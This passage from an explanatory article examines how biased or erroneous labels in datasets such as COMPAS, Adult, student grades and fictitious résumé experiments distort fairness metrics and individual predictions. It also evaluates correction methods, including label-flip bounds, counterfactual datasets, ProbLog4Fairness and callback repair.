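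Fawkes and colleagues then reversed the main assumption, so that every error was a false positive label and nobody reoffended undetected. They consider this less realistic for COMPAS, but it shows how much the direction of the errors matters. Suppose 185 Black defendants, or 5%, have a rearrest but did not reoffend. By the same kind of arithmetic as before, the group's false positive rate could be between 41% and 50%, and its precision between 54% and 63%. These errors can only lower precision, whereas hidden recidivists can only raise it. If the errors are also unrelated to the score, the false negative rate changes but the false positive rate keeps its recorded value.

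Assumptions that narrow the bounds can be wrong, and Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones produce the result.

They also repeated the exercise on 14 datasets, with three types of model trained to satisfy one of six fairness criteria. On average, demographic parity was the most robust to data errors, as expected since it doesn't use the label, and equal precision was the least robust. The order varied somewhat, and the false negative rate was among the most fragile measures on German credit and several education datasets. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, errors in up to 5% of labels combined with up to 5% of people missing allowed the largest violation mathematically possible. Women with a high-income label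 make up less than 4% of Adult's rows, so errors in 5% of labels could, in the worst case, affect all of them. Errors concentrated like this are much less likely than errors spread across the dataset, and bounds this wide mainly show that an analyst needs to know something about where the errors are.

### Would one person's prediction change?

All of these calculations keep the model fixed and test whether a finding about groups would change. A defendant or loan applicant may instead want to know whether the model would have treated them differently if a few people in its training data had other labels.

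Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, answered this exactly for linear regression used as a classifier. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the model's output for a person is a weighted sum of all the training labels,

output = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ,

and the prediction is positive if the output is above zero. The weights depend only on people's features, so correcting a label doesn't change them. Suppose someone's output is 0.30 and the most influential positive labels each have a weight of 0.02. Flipping one of them lowers the output by 0.04, so eight flips reverse the prediction. To find the worst case, an analyst flips the labels with the largest effect first and stops at the maximum number that might be wrong.

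They tested this on the newer census income data, using people in Wisconsin and a cut-off of $50,000:

| Share of training labels that might be wrong | Test predictions that could change |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.25% | 18.6% |
| 0.5% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 49.3% |
| 2% | 76.7% |
| 5% | 98.3% |

These figures assume that any label could be wrong, and that a different set of labels could be wrong for each person. Fewer predictions are at risk if an analyst has reason to think only some labels are suspect. When Meyer and colleagues allowed errors in up to 12% of all labels, no prediction was safe. When they allowed changes only from high to low income among white people, more than 60% were safe. When they allowed changes only from low to high income among Black people, more than 95% were safe, mostly because Black people made up less than 2% of the data.

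Across five states, restricting the errors to Black people's labels made predictions much more stable for white people but only slightly more stable for Black people. This makes sense if a person's prediction depends most on the labels of similar people. When any label could be wrong, women's predictions were less stable than men's in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Label errors can therefore affect one group's predictions more than another's, even when average accuracy is the same for both groups.

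Neural networks have no such formula, and retraining one on every possible set of labels would take far too long. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, search for a set that works. A counterfactual dataset is a copy of the training data with a few labels flipped, on which the same training procedure gives the person a different prediction. The search has four steps:

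1. Rank the training labels by their influence on the person's prediction in a linear regression, as in the 2023 method.
2. Rank them again by how similarly the network processes the two people, measured by how many of its internal units switch on or off for both.
3. Average the two rankings and flip the top label.
4. Retrain the network. If the prediction hasn't changed, try other highly ranked labels, then flip two labels, and so on up to the limit.

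Kim and colleagues set the limit at 0.1% of the training labels, or 4 people in COMPAS and 28 in Adult. They tested 200 people from each dataset, and used rules to select which people to test and which training labels could change. For each person tested in COMPAS, between 225 and 887 training labels were eligible to change.

| Dataset | Predictions changed | After flipping one label, on the first attempt | Changed with randomly chosen flips |
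|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | 3 | 10 |
| Adult | 44 of 200 (22%) | 7 | 15 |

These counts are minimums, because the search can miss a set of labels that would change a prediction if flipped. On smaller datasets, Kim and colleagues could check every eligible label one at a time. In the German credit data, flipping a single label out of 600 could change the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and the search found all 38. In a dataset of student grades, it found 20 of the 24 such people.

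A changed prediction is weak evidence that biased labels harmed someone. The method searches for labels that would change a prediction if they were wrong, but it provides no evidence that they are wrong. Retraining a neural network from a different random starting point can also change borderline predictions, even with identical data. Kim and colleagues fixed the starting point so that only the labels varied, but a prediction that depends on one label may also depend on the starting point.

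The results with random flips suggest how much the location of the errors matters. The random search changed only 5% of predictions in COMPAS and 7.5% in Adult, despite making up to 40 and 280 attempts per person, respectively. A few scattered recording errors would rarely decide a particular person's outcome. Errors concentrated among people with similar features are more dangerous, and uneven policing of neighbourhoods could produce such errors.

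## Do corrections work when the true labels are known?

Corrections can work well if the analyst knows how often labels are flipped and the errors follow the assumed pattern. To test corrections, researchers have flipped labels at random, asked people to guess students' exam results, and used employers' replies to fictitious résumés. Several popular fairness methods scored well on the biased labels but poorly on the true or repaired ones. None of these tests used true labels for reoffending or income.

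### What artificial flips do to a model

The simplest way to know which labels are wrong is to create the errors, as Choi and colleagues did with FairPC's artificial data and Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi did with Adult. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* used seven datasets and changed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. It didn't try to correct the flips, and it tested the models on the original labels, so the results show how much damage a correction would have to undo.

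In this study, "positive" means the more desirable outcome, which for COMPAS is no rearrest. The flips therefore record Black defendants who were not rearrested as rearrested. This imitates wrongful arrests and provides little evidence about the more common error in arrest data, where people reoffend without being arrested. In Adult, the flips record high-earning women as low earners.

The table shows how often a logistic regression correctly predicted the desirable outcome:

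| Labels flipped | Adult: high-earning women | Adult: high-earning men | COMPAS: Black defendants not rearrested | COMPAS: white defendants not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 61% | 68% | 85% |
| 20% | 40% | 61% | 55% | 76% |
| 80% | 7% | 60% | 11% | 33% |
| 100% | 5% | 60% | 7% | 22% |

The models did not use sex or race as a feature. In Adult, however, a model given the other columns for a random man and a random woman can tell which is which 93% of the time, so the income model could learn to give women low scores without affecting men's. The COMPAS features predict race much less well (69% on the same test), so the false rearrests of Black defendants also raised the predicted risk of white defendants. This effect was larger because Black defendants are about 60% of the two groups in the data.

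Much of the damage did not show up in overall accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell only from 77% to 73% on Adult. On COMPAS it did not fall when 20% of the labels were flipped, although the model wrongly predicted rearrest for many more people in both groups. The gap between groups can also be misleading. When all the labels were flipped, a support vector classifier, another type of model, predicted rearrest for everyone in COMPAS, so the gap was zero.

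On the Adult dataset, flipping the labels of 20% of high-earning women widened the equal opportunity gap, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, from 8 points to 21. Removing every woman from the training data also widened it to 21 points.

The study also proposes a measure for detecting label bias without clean labels. It compares how well a model separates positives from negatives within and across groups. In most datasets, the measure rose as the researchers flipped more labels, but it barely changed on COMPAS.

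### Labels that people got wrong

Random flips treat everyone with the same group and label alike, whereas people who judge others also react to traits such as drinking or not studying much. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presented a dataset with these more realistic errors. For each of 856 high-school students, it has one label from a real exam and one from a stranger's guess. Lenders and Calders consider the exam results fair because every student could take the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how well they would have done the job. Their full paper is *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), and *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) gives further details.

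Each participant ranked eight students and guessed their grades out of 20, using profiles that listed characteristics such as sex, study time and alcohol consumption. Some participants, but not all, first saw material that suggested boys do worse, such as two boys with grades of 5 and 10 next to a girl with a 17. In a preliminary experiment, participants guessed lower grades for some profiles when the student appeared as a boy instead of a girl.

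Lenders and Calders turned the answers into pass-or-fail labels in two ways. One uses the guessed grade, with 10 as the pass mark. The other fails the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight, passes the two highest-ranked, and keeps the exam result for the rest. The counts in the thesis give these flip rates:

| Error | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam, labeled as failing (guessed grades) | 12% | 23% |
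| Failed the exam, labeled as passing (guessed grades) | 84% | 54% |
| Passed the exam, labeled as failing (ranking) | 15% | 30% |
| Failed the exam, labeled as passing (ranking) | 25% | 9% |

Both errors favour girls under both methods. In reality, 84% of girls and 81% of boys passed the exam, but the ranking labels show 76% for girls and 58% for boys.

The errors also depend on features other than sex. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, the ranking method labeled 94 as failing although they had passed the exam. Among students who drank the most, 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys were mislabeled this way. Boys were still mislabeled more often overall because they made up most of the heavy drinkers. A correction that applies the same flip rate to all boys would undercorrect for those who drink heavily and overcorrect for those who don't.

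### Methods that look better on biased labels

Using four fairness methods, Lenders trained models on the biased ranking labels, then scored them against both those labels and the actual exam results. Massaging brought boys' and girls' predicted pass rates closer together but made predictions of the actual exam results less accurate. So did a method that repeatedly retrains a model with different weights on its errors until it satisfies demographic parity. Both methods seemed effective when scored against the biased labels.

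Situation testing did better on the exam results, especially when combined with logistic regression. This method compares people with similar members of the other group to find labels that look discriminatory. Its success makes sense because the participants' stereotypes led them to treat similar boys and girls differently. The ranking of the four methods may not hold elsewhere, because the data covered only 856 students and one type of bias.

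Larger datasets show the same problem with biased test labels. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, used results from online university courses in which men and women passed at similar rates. They subtracted points from one sex's scores before turning them into pass-or-fail labels, then tested eight fairness methods. Massaging again looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones.

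In a course with 7,040 students, the methods that scored best against the original labels changed the model's least certain predictions, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. The versions that aimed for demographic parity or equal opportunity did best, although both scored poorly against the biased labels. They did well partly because the two groups' original pass rates were almost equal, so the test favoured methods that aim for equal rates.

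Legast and colleagues conclude that researchers need unbiased test labels, but describe datasets with both kinds of label as very scarce.

### Writing the flip rates as a program

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2026) lets an analyst describe the suspected errors in a short program. It uses ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with a stated probability. For biased labels, the program contains these rules for each group:

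- A neural network estimates t, the chance that a person is truly positive.
- A true positive gets a negative label with probability m.
- A true negative gets a positive label with probability f.

The system uses these rules to calculate the chance of a positive recorded label, which is again r = f + (1 − m − f) × t. Training compares r with the recorded label and adjusts the network, so the network learns to predict the true label. After training, the analyst removes the rules and uses the network's own predictions.

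Suppose police miss 40% of reoffenders and never arrest the wrong person, and the network gives someone a 70% chance of reoffending. The rules turn this into a 42% chance of arrest. If the person has no arrest on file, the usual loss is −log(0.58), or 0.54, compared with −log(0.30), or 1.20, without the rules. With the rules, training lowers the network's estimate less than a third as strongly, because the person may have reoffended without being caught. If the person was arrested, training raises the estimate as strongly as it would without the rules.

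Unlike the corrected loss that Wang and colleagues used, this loss is never negative, because the correction changes the prediction instead.

The same language can describe biased features. For example, days worked in the past three years is a poor measure of job stability for women who took maternity leave. Suppose a woman's record shows low job stability, and 30% of such records for women are wrong. If the network predicts a 40% chance of repaying a loan for people with low stability and 70% for similar people with high stability, the system takes a weighted average: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49%. Analysts can also combine rules for biased labels and features, or add rules for historical disadvantage.

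However, the analyst has to supply the flip rates, since the recorded labels alone cannot determine them.

### How accurate do the flip rates need to be?

The researchers first tested ProbLog4Fairness on artificial datasets of 10,000 cases, where they knew the rates. It was almost as accurate as a network trained on the true labels, and the difference between its average predictions for the groups was also about right. Massaging and a method that adjusts predictions to equalize the groups' rates were less accurate. When the groups' true base rates differed, those two methods removed the real difference as well as the bias, whereas ProbLog4Fairness removed only the bias.

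Next, the researchers set the true flip rate to 30% and gave the system different values for it. Accuracy was highest at the correct value, and small errors did little harm. But this may not hold when flips are more common. If there are no false positives and the analyst's value for m is 10 points too high, someone with a 40% risk appears to have a 47% risk when the true m is 30%, and a 60% risk when it is 70%. For drug offences, where police miss most offenders, the estimate of m would have to be much more precise.

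Analysts could estimate the flip rates from a small set of clean labels. The researchers calculate that 184 people known to be truly positive are enough to estimate one group's m to within 10 points with 95% confidence. A margin of 5 points would take about 740 people. Estimating the other flip rate requires a separate sample of true negatives, and each group needs its own samples.

### ProbLog4Fairness on the student data

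On the student dataset, ProbLog4Fairness had a higher F1 score on the exam results than massaging, the rate-equalizing method, or leaving out the student's sex. The difference between its predictions for boys and girls was also close to the real difference. When the researchers scored the models on the biased labels instead, the rival methods appeared to do better.

ProbLog4Fairness had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers calculated its flip rates from the exam results, which the other methods did not use. The test shows that good flip rates are useful, but not that the system works well without them. Even with these rates, ProbLog4Fairness did worse than a network trained on the exam results. One likely reason is that the guesses also depended on study time and drinking, while the program used only one pair of flip rates for each sex.

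Simpler programs did better. One assumed that no student who failed was labeled as passing, and another assumed that all girls' labels were correct. Both assumptions are false for this dataset, but both raised the F1 score. Only 67 girls and 82 boys failed the exam, so the estimates of how often failing students were labeled as passing were probably too imprecise to help. An analyst with few clean labels may get better results by ignoring a flip rate than by using a poor estimate of it.

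A test on photographs of celebrities' faces suggests that it helps to let flip rates depend on more than one trait. The task was to detect whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and other researchers had already cleaned the labels. Correcting for errors related to smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones together worked better than correcting for any one of them, but achieved only part of the improvement that came from training on the cleaned labels.

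### Job applicants with randomly assigned ages

Exam results show what students achieved, but in hiring the aim is usually a fair label, such as whether an employer who ignored age would have called an applicant back. Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The economists varied the applicants' ages but kept their skills and experience comparable.

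In the data Sariola and colleagues analysed, employers called back 19% of younger applicants (aged about 30) and 14% of middle-aged and older ones. FairPC's assumption of equal base rates is justified in this experiment because the résumés were equally good on average across age groups.

The experiment cannot show which applicants lost a callback because of their age. The callback rates would be the same if about 5 in every 100 older applicants lost one, or if 8 did and another 3 got one because the employer preferred someone older.

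### Choosing which callbacks to change

To repair the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimate how much each applicant's age affected their chance of a callback:

1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from the résumé and age group.
2. Predict each applicant's chance twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference is the estimated effect of being younger.
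3. Among younger applicants with a callback, find the one with the largest effect and remove the callback.
4. Find an older applicant without a callback whose label age probably influenced, and add one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both groups have the same callback rate.

For example, if the model gives a résumé a 22% chance of a callback when the applicant is younger and 12% when the applicant is older, the effect of age is 10 percentage points. Applied to all the data at once, the procedure would need about 408 swaps to bring both groups to a callback rate of 15.6%. This would remove about one in six of the younger group's callbacks.

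Step 4 of the published algorithm chooses the older applicant for whom age had the smallest effect, although the stated aim is to change the labels that age influenced most. This may be a misprint. If the experiments followed it, the new callbacks went to the older applicants least likely to have lost one because of their age.

The procedure resembles massaging, but it selects people by the estimated effect of age instead of by their overall score. This is a better reason to change a label, but the estimates are rough. Without any repair, the random forest ranked a randomly chosen applicant who got a callback above one who didn't only 57.6% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The method also keeps the total number of callbacks fixed, which assumes that a fair employer would have made the same number. Such an employer might instead have called back more older applicants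 without rejecting any younger ones.

### The same model looks biased in opposite directions

Sariola and colleagues then compared models trained on different versions of the data. Each model selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, matching the overall callback rate. The gap in the table is the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive number means that the model favours younger applicants who should not get a callback. These results are for random forests:

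| Training data | Test labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equalized callback rates | Original | −3.1 |
| Equalized callback rates | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 |

To equalize callback rates in the training data, the researchers randomly deleted older applicants who had not received a callback. When tested on the original labels, this seemed to leave a slight bias in favour of older applicants. When tested on the repaired labels, the bias against older applicants remained. It was 9.5 points for a neural network, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

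An example from the paper shows how much the test labels matter. Two groups each have 100 people without a callback, and a model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, so their false positive rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. If 20 younger applicants should not have had their callbacks, and the model selected 15 of them, the younger group's rate rises to 45 in 120, or 37.5%. If 20 older applicants should have had a callback, and the model selected 15 of them, the older group's rate falls to 5 in 80, or 6.25%. The gap is now about 31 points, although the model's predictions are the same.

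Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 points to 1.7, the paper's "up to 60%" reduction, and lowered its ability to rank applicants by about one percentage point. But the researchers repaired the training and test labels with the same kind of estimate. If the method often picks the wrong people, a model trained on its output can learn the same mistakes and still score well on the test. The 60% reduction is therefore partly evidence that the model learned what the repair method does. Comparing the shares of younger and older applicants that each model selects would avoid this problem, because it needs no labels and the résumés were comparable by design.

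The pattern was stronger when discrimination was greater. The researchers removed older applicants with callbacks until the gap in callback rates was 10 points. For random forests trained on equalized rates, the gap in false positive rates was −3.8 points on the original labels and 13.3 points on the repaired ones. Training on repaired labels reduced the 13.3-point gap to 4.9 points.

Ordinary hiring records are harder to repair, because applicants' qualifications can differ by age. To imitate this, the researchers selected a sample in which 90% of younger applicants but 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers favoured. The neural network trained on equalized rates appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against the original labels, but younger ones by 27 points when measured against the repaired labels. It is less clear that callback rates should be equal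 in such a sample, because more of the younger applicants have a skill that employers want. An analyst would first have to decide whether it is fair to prefer Spanish speakers for the job.

### Could similar tests cover arrests and income?

Researchers can send employers invented résumés, but they can't study recidivism with invented people, so the true labels would have to come from real ones, for instance through confidential interviews. The student experiment is a closer model, since it compares a judgement with a fact about the same person. But its participants knew only a few things about each student, all of which are in the dataset. An arrest can depend on things a recidivism dataset rarely records, such as whether a neighbour called the police or a patrol car was nearby.

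A more relevant test on COMPAS would imitate missed arrests by changing some rearrested people's labels to "not rearrested", at different rates by race and neighbourhood. Like the earlier tests with artificial flips, it would not show whether a method finds reoffenders whom police never caught.

For income, a résumé experiment could measure discrimination in callbacks, and perhaps in starting salaries. It would miss earlier discrimination that affected women's education or occupation, because it gives its fictitious applicants comparable skills and experience. It also couldn't show whether women or their husbands misreported their pay to the survey.
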